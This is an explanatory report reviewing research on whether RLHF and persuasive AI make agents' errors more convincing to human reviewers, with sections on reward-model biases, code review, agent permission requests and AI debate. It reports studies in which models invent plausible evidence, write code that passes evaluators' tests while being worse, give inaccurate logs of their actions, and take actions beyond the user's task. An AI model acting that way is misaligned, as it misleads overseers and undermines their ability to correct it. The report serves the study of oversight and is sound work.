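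AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that other researchers, who ran experiments on swaying voters, believe people were persuaded by compelling messages rather than by any belief in the authority of AI. If the same is true of code review, an agent could persuade an engineer who has no special respect for AI just by having more to say.

The strongest argument that persuasion matters less outside experiments is that people rarely sit through it. Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve. The argument is convincing for elections, because most people would rather do something else than debate policy with a chatbot, but it hardly applies to reviewers, whose job is to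 read what agents write.

Reviewers may also work with the same agent for months. Gausen says that influence can build up with repeated exposure, though the weekly surveys in Velez's study showed no clear growth over eight weeks. The chatbot in that study gave people an argument in very small doses, which they could ignore. Unlike anyone in these experiments, a reviewer has to rely on the agent for facts every day, and so may come to see it as an authority.

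Persuasion fades over time, but this is also less reassuring for oversight than for elections. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their 2026 participants, most of them after five to ten months, the changes in attitude had shrunk substantially and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. A voter persuaded in May may have recovered by November, but an engineer reviewing code has to be convinced only until its release, and the faulty code may already be handling payments when the doubts return.

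The agent also doesn't need to change the engineer's mind much. Velez's open conversation shifted people's views by only about half a point on a five-point scale, but that was enough to move 21% more of them across the line between supporting and not supporting a policy. Approval is also a yes-or-no decision, so a modest push could settle it for an engineer who is close to saying yes.

A company could limit how much its agents write when someone questions them. In Hackenburg's experiment, holding the AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect of nearly 14 points by about 4, which left it as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater. In a code review, a shorter answer might also omit the detail that would have revealed the fault.

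## Does training on human approval produce convincing errors?

Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately made models more persuasive by choosing whichever reply seemed likely to shift someone's opinion most. Few developers try to do this, but many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which could unintentionally make an agent's errors more convincing if raters approve wrong answers that look right.

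### Correctness, ratings and reward

Wen and colleagues explain the problem with three quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the output is right | Experts with no time limit, or thorough tests |
| Human rating | Whether a person approves of the output | Individual raters, usually short of time |
| Learned reward | The rating a person would probably give | A reward model that imitates raters |

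Developers want correct answers, but checking correctness or collecting human ratings for every output would cost too much. Instead, they train the model to score well with a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and picks up the raters' mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried raters may judge by superficial features, and that a form with no "unsure" option can produce ratings that reflect no real preference.

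An invented example shows how the reward and the ratings can rise while correctness stays where it was. Suppose the chance that a rater approves an answer follows this rule, and the reward model has learned the rule perfectly:

approval = 40% + 25% if the answer is right + 20% if it is well written

A model that is right half the time and writes badly gets 52.5% approval. If it learns to write every answer well, its approval rises to 72.5% while its accuracy stays at 50%, and raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, up from 40%. If it instead learns to be right 70% of the time but still writes badly, its approval rises only to 57.5%. Learning to write well is probably easier than learning to be right more often.

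Even so, a correct answer earns an extra 25 points whatever its style, so the same training also pushes the model towards accuracy. This fails if the model can't work out the right answer or the reward model can't recognise it.

Training can also exploit flaws in the reward model that people don't share. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that earlier researchers rewarded for its score on ROUGE, a simple automatic measure. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable. Anyone who sees such a summary will reject it, so it does little harm. A flaw that raters share is more dangerous because the output then misleads its readers, and it may also mislead the developers if they measure progress by people's ratings.

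### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

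The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

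Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups had passed a training round that screened out careless people, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

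| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rates come from questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase.

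With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were right less than half the time. They seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, but their overall approval rose by only 6. If about half the answers were wrong, they must have approved a smaller share of the right ones than before.

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the models' outputs after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

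### What made the wrong outputs convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more plausible. For example, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics about the benefits to the British and Australian economies. One evaluator wrote "Agree!" and cited the statistics as a reason.

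The trained model also chose real extracts from the passage that seemed to support its wrong answers, which could mislead even someone who looked them up. Its arguments became more consistent too. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards, its reasoning errors were subtler, and evaluators more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer.

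After RLHF, the model's wrong programs convinced people without any expert prose, by passing all of the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. Wrong programs from before RLHF usually failed the first test. The later programs could still be worse overall. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier one failed an evaluator's test.

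RLHF also made the wrong programs harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small, named, single-purpose pieces of code) and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their tests. The trained model also wrote fewer of the lines that evaluators had learned to check first, such as those that crash on unusual inputs. Apparent authority helps explain the errors on questions about passages, but evaluators accepted these programs because they passed the checks that people had time to make.

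Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness directly. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the question task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, and not simply further training, made the errors convincing.

Inspecting the model's internal workings didn't reveal the errors either. Other researchers had deliberately trained a different model to write flawed code when a trigger appears, and one detector works almost perfectly on that model. When Wen and colleagues tried the same detector on the model that had been through RLHF, it did little better than guessing, so a company can't assume that a tool for catching deliberate sabotage will also catch mistakes that training has made convincing.

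### A reward model that never saw the story

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training set-up may have produced much of this result. They reran the original code and got the same pattern on the questions, where reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. The original model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

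The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. With those passages, the model could do little except guess an answer and argue for it.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether it was true. In terms of the invented example, the reward no longer included the 25 points for a right answer, which the model had little chance of earning anyway.

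The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read.

They then fixed the question task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

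Chandna and colleagues had put their objections to Wen and colleagues, who replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that raters in practice have too little time to check a long article, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage is meant to reproduce this situation. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that their own study had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or instructed it to do so.

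The reply is partly convincing. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so real raters do judge some arguments on plausibility. But a rater with the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The reply is weaker on the shortened passages, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to train a model mostly on questions it can't answer. Wen and colleagues had also described their method as standard practice, and they didn't mention either choice in their paper.

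### What the rerun leaves open

Chandna and colleagues showed that a better set-up makes the model more accurate, but they didn't repeat the human study or measure whether people find the remaining errors more convincing. A model could become more accurate while its errors become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate rose as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would approve about 20 wrong ones, compared with about 24 before. They would accept fewer errors overall but be less likely to catch any given one, as with the authoritative agent that wrote 1,000 reports.

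They also reran only one of the three experiments. The task-specific reward model never had access to the passages either, even during training on people's judgements, so the same objection applies to it. They did little on the programming task beyond measuring how much text the code had cut.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full passages had mattered, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone can't explain the original pattern, so the choice of model or the instructions must have contributed. They had too little computing power to find out which.

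Their definition of the problem in that run was also narrow, because it required accuracy to fall. It excludes a model that argues better over time while its accuracy stays at 50%, though such a model would worry an overseer just as much. Only a study with human judges could detect that the model had become more convincing.

### Do raters still punish doubt?

RLHF could also make errors more convincing by teaching a model not to admit doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against expressing uncertainty in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Each dataset contained pairs of texts and recorded which one raters preferred. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%),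 so raters disliked hedging and preferred plain statements, but weren't drawn to confident wording as such.

These differences are small, and they don't prove that raters disliked the hedging itself. Writers hedge when they don't know the answer, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

The reward model trained on this data had a much clearer preference. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings such as "I think it's" in replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Consistent with these scores, the versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 they tested expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before RLHF, but certainty more often after it.

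Later work found the same bias in other reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested favoured answers that came with a high confidence score. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that RLHF makes models' wording more overconfident, but also cites evidence that their stated numerical confidence can become more accurate.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a leading benchmark. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then repeated the test with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer.

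| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model that Zhou and colleagues tested) | 9.4 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (top of the benchmark) | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points |

The newer models lost more accuracy than the old one, but this doesn't show that the bias has grown. The old model scored close to chance on some of the questions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

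On school mathematics, the top model scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong in the same way and only one was hedged, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. A language model trained against these scores would do better to state its answers plainly, whether right or wrong, so training would give it no incentive to tell an overseer when it was unsure.

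The bias against hedged answers looks fairly easy to repair. Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones and removed it from the reward models' calculations. The penalty for hedging almost disappeared, and the models did as well as before on a general benchmark. Developers have already overcorrected an older bias, the preference for long answers, so the four newer models now give correct answers lower scores for being wordy. The same kind of repair didn't work on the bias toward agreeing with the user, and all five models often preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

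Fein and colleagues tested reward models that anyone can download, mostly on questions with a known answer. They didn't train a language model to see whether it would learn to bluff. The reward models inside AI companies may behave differently. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), reward models that give a single score remain the default, but DeepSeek-V4 grades its own outputs against written criteria instead of using one. Such criteria could include an instruction not to penalise honest doubt.

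### The incentive and its size

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already affected real products through feedback from users rather than from paid raters. They also consider the danger plausible for future models. But they object that Wen's experiment reveals little about how strongly the incentive operates in ordinary RLHF, and that it probably exaggerates the effect.

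Another experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF increased approval of a model's replies but made them less honest. The share of replies that got the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model that has learned not to hedge can still use weasel words, because they avoid a commitment without admitting any doubt.

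The size of the effect is now unknown. The false positive rate on questions rose by about 24 points when the model mostly couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it. An agent may face similar conditions when a task is beyond its ability and its raters have no time to check its work. But the figure is a poor estimate of the effect of RLHF when the model can learn to answer correctly.

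The 18-point rise on programs is more credible because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. It still comes from ten students and one small model, and the increase in the students' errors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The programming result is more relevant to the payments engineer. If training rewarded the agent for passing a few simple tests, then two or three quick tests by the engineer may be weak evidence that the retry code is safe. A large set of tests that the agent has never seen would be better evidence. The company could also have reviewers send back any change they can't follow, since the evaluators who could read the code often found the fault without running it.

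## Do people who supervise AI agents catch their errors?

In most of the experiments so far, people decided whether to believe an AI's answer. Someone who supervises an agent decides whether to accept work it has already done or allow its next step. Three studies from 2026 tested how well people do this.

Overseers rarely watch an agent from start to finish. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent uses a web browser. The overseer sees a plan before the work begins, then a log that describes each step, summaries of groups of steps, and screenshots. The agent asks permission before doing anything it can't undo, and it finishes with an answer and a summary of how it got there.

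The agent writes nearly all of this, apart from the screenshots and a live view of the browser. Its account can be wrong, so an overseer can read it and still miss an error. One participant ordered a pizza through the agent and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

### Code that passes the checks

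In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) put 36 people who knew at least basic Python in a position much like the payments engineer's. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't detect.

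Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants readily found the visible failures, but they left 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (about 61%) unfixed. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

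Few of these failures came from not checking at all:

| What happened in the 43 failed tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

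One task was to add up a member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have revealed this, and a test with a cancelled charge but no refund would have missed it. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have found the error, because the code would have returned $50 instead of zero.

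Participants seem to have trusted the solutions in large part because the checks passed. One participant who ran the tests and the compulsory checks said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

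People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked indicated whether they had caught a defect better than their confidence did. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point out of five higher for the one they fixed. A company could therefore ask its reviewers whether they checked a change more or less carefully than usual, instead of asking how sure they are that it works.

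The 61% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The tasks were also short and had nothing at stake, and at least one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason.

### A clearer display

If overseers miss errors because the agent's log is long and tedious, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

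In the first study, participants used an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

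The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible plan shows that the agent knew how to approach the task, but it may still have carried out a step wrongly. The payments engineer could likewise accept faulty retry code after reading a well-organised account of how the agent had changed it.

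For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked everything to the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the original interface and four with the new one.

| | Original interface | New interface |
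|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface did not meaningfully change accuracy. The averages they report imply that participants caught no more errors with it, approving 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a false positive rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original interface.

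The new interface also made people's confidence less useful for finding their mistakes. With the original interface, people were much less sure of their mistaken approvals than of their correct ones, so a manager could have found many of the mistakes by rechecking the approvals they were unsure of. People were about equally sure of both when they used the new interface.

These figures come from very few decisions. The rise in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the time saved could be zero. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

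The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. They looked like the results of an inspection, but the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick.

### Asking for permission

Overseers may do better when an agent asks before it acts, because a single request is easier to judge than a finished piece of work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

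One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task, to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

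| | Asked every time | Model referred some requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive requests that people approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Excessive actions that went ahead | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

Writing rules in advance led to more excessive actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the excessive requests they saw. Only 15 excessive actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule, while "never" rules blocked 31.

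The 67% approval rate isn't directly comparable with the 40%. People who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would then not see the request, so those who answered it were more lenient. The last row of the table avoids this problem because it counts every excessive action, whether or not anyone saw a request. After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that reviewed each action individually, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points.

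Before collecting the data, Yan had planned to compare how much each arrangement blocked. The analyses of which rules people chose and how often they approved the requests they saw were exploratory. The roughly 14-point difference between the rules and the model's referrals was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the randomly assigned participants alone showed a similar pattern.

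Some approvals in this study weren't mistakes. Of the people who were asked every time, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't requested it. Only 21% approved the public post about travelling. The same group let 94% of the necessary actions go ahead, so they could distinguish these from the excessive ones fairly well. The 40% is better evidence of how easily an agent can extend its own task than of how often people miss a clear error.

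Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so it isn't known why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so the least protected group had no obvious reason to worry.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the agent makes its request. For private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked both excessive actions without stopping any necessary ones. The payments company could decide in advance that an agent working on retry code may never read customer records. The engineer then wouldn't decide whether to grant access, however convincingly the agent argued for it.

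### Nobody varied the agent's manner

None of these three studies varied how authoritative the agent sounded. Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code was faulty and whether the fault was visible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the layout, and Yan used the same neutral description of each action in every group. The studies show that overseers miss many of agents' errors, but they can't show how many more overseers would miss if the agent sounded more expert.

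*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the confidence and detail of an AI's answers in an experiment with 304 people, but participants read the answers rather than supervising the AI's actions. More detail and a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's view, while very confident wording could make them less likely to change their minds.

The studies of agents suggest different guesses about what such an experiment would find. The participant who believed the log about the pizza order relied on the agent's words, as did those who approved an answer because the process sounded reasonable. A more expert style could plausibly make such mistakes more common. Dissanayake's participants relied heavily on passing tests, so better prose might make little difference to them.

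To settle this, researchers would have to vary only the style of the agent's justification and count how many faulty changes reviewers approved. Assuming the usual statistical standards and independent reviews, detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 61% to 71% would take roughly 350 reviews of faulty work in each style. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 reviews of faulty work in total.

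### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment.

They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can review and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. People who hand their work to an agent also get less practice at it and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less ready to take over when a machine fails as the machine does more of the work.

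Mitchell and colleagues describe another potential problem, though they don't claim to have observed it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, a tired overseer's approvals will count as much as an alert one's. Training could then favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The overseer would be acting as a rater who rewards convincing errors.

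The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some support for the claim about attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to make people relax, but those 11 tasks came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

Other results from the same experiment count against the broader claim. Participants completed the six tasks in two rounds and saw their results after the first. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. In the second round, more of their checks could expose the defect and they interpreted the evidence better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, but supervising an agent didn't make them worse at catching errors within a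 single session.

Participants who often delegated work to agents also did no worse than the rest. This is weak evidence against the claim that supervision erodes people's skills, because those participants may have been better programmers to begin with. But much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also indirect, because it concerns people who use AI for their own work. One study, for example, measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. A proper test of the claim would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how well they work without the agent.

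Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The improvement in the second round suggests that people can adapt when they learn what they missed, but the payments engineer may never learn this.

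As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could measure its own false positive rate this way, and could even run the missing experiment on style with its own staff. They also propose tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers tire. This would test directly whether the agent was adapting to weak oversight, but it requires a reliable measure of tiredness. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results against the reviewers they were meant to help.

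### What the law asks about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias mainly through awareness. According to the text published by the European Commission, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" that they may rely on that output automatically or too much. The article requires effective human oversight but sets no limit on the share of errors overseers may miss.

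Knowing that checks are limited seems to offer little protection on its own. Dissanayake's participants knew that the checks were basic and still trusted code that had passed them. After seeing their failures in the first round, they caught more defects in the second, but when they missed one, they were about as confident as before. Specific feedback about missed errors may therefore help overseers more than a general reminder that people trust machines too much.

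Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Yan's results support their concern about design. The three groups saw identical descriptions of the same actions, but the way the system asked for decisions changed how much they let through.

The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. With this rule, catching an error doesn't depend on one person noticing their own bias, but two people who both trust the system could still make the same mistake.

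None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

They will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An agent that only edits payment code would probably not count as high-risk even then, so the engineer's company would have to decide for itself how much time and evidence its reviewers need.

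## Can a more persuasive AI help its judge?

The payments company could give its reviewers a second AI to argue against the first. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, persuasive AI could help an overseer who hears from two opposing systems, even though it would endanger one who hears from a single system.

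In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues made AI advisers progressively more persuasive and measured how often a judge then chose the right answer. They tested both a single adviser (consultancy) and two opposing advisers (debate). Their strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, is now well out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

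### A story the judge can't read

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the text. Each question offered the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The AI advisers had the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens, and could quote from it. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly. In consultancies, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In debates, two copies of the same model argued for the two answers. Both formats ran for three rounds and had the same 900-word limit.

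To make an adviser more persuasive, the researchers had it draft several versions of each argument. Another model, which hadn't seen the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade the judge, regardless of accuracy.

As lone consultants became more persuasive, the judges' accuracy fell. As debaters became more persuasive, it rose. Both of these curves come from AI judges. With people, Khan and colleagues mainly compared the two formats at a single, high level of persuasiveness:

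| Judges | No adviser | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People did better with a consultant who was wrong half the time than with no adviser, probably because they learned something about the story from the verified quotations. But they did better still with two advisers who disagreed.

### What the opponent adds

A judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often the judge accepts a consultant who is right and how often the judge rejects one who is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right consultants and 25% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then the average of 85% and 75%, or 80%. If the consultants become more persuasive and the two acceptance rates rise to 90% and 50%, accuracy falls to 70%. Khan and colleagues saw acceptance rise more for wrong consultants than for right ones. They suggest that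 the models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so the wrong consultants had more room to improve.

In a debate, the judge has to reject one side, so accuracy depends on the gap between the two. Khan and colleagues measured this gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use. They rated each model separately for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. If the lead is the first rating minus the second, then in a debate between two copies of the model:

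chance that the right side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives the side arguing for the right answer a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives it 76%. If extra persuasiveness adds the same number of points to both sides' ratings, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy rose in this experiment because the more persuasive debaters had a larger lead when they argued for the right answer. Debate doesn't guarantee a larger lead, and a trick that helped liars more than honest debaters would lower accuracy.

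The human judges' mistakes suggest why the correct side gained more. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts, out of 953, and recorded one or more causes for each.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a wrong consultant | 74% | not applicable |
| Judge believed a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | not applicable |
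| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| The side with the right answer didn't properly answer its opponent | not applicable | 26% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that didn't. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and got none, which told them little because an honest consultant might have had none to give. In a debate, the opponent has the same story and a reason to find the missing passage. Greater skill can help a consultant hide that passage, but it also makes an opponent more likely to quote it.

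Plain gullibility explains only 14% of the errors in consultancy. Most of the misled judges had seen real quotations and reasoned from them, so a plainer style probably wouldn't have helped them much. The payments engineer could be misled the same way if the agent accurately quotes a rule from the database's documentation but leaves out the next paragraph, which says the rule no longer applies. Asking the agent whether it left anything out may not help, but a second agent looking for faults could quote the missing paragraph.

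### Does the reversal hold for people?

Khan's human results show that people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but not how their accuracy changes as advisers become more persuasive. In a smaller experiment, people judged two weaker models. These models were less persuasive as consultants, and people judged their debates less accurately than debates between GPT-4 models. That fits the rising curve for debate. However, the smaller experiment used different questions, and the two weaker models did about equally well with people even though AI judges had rated them far apart.

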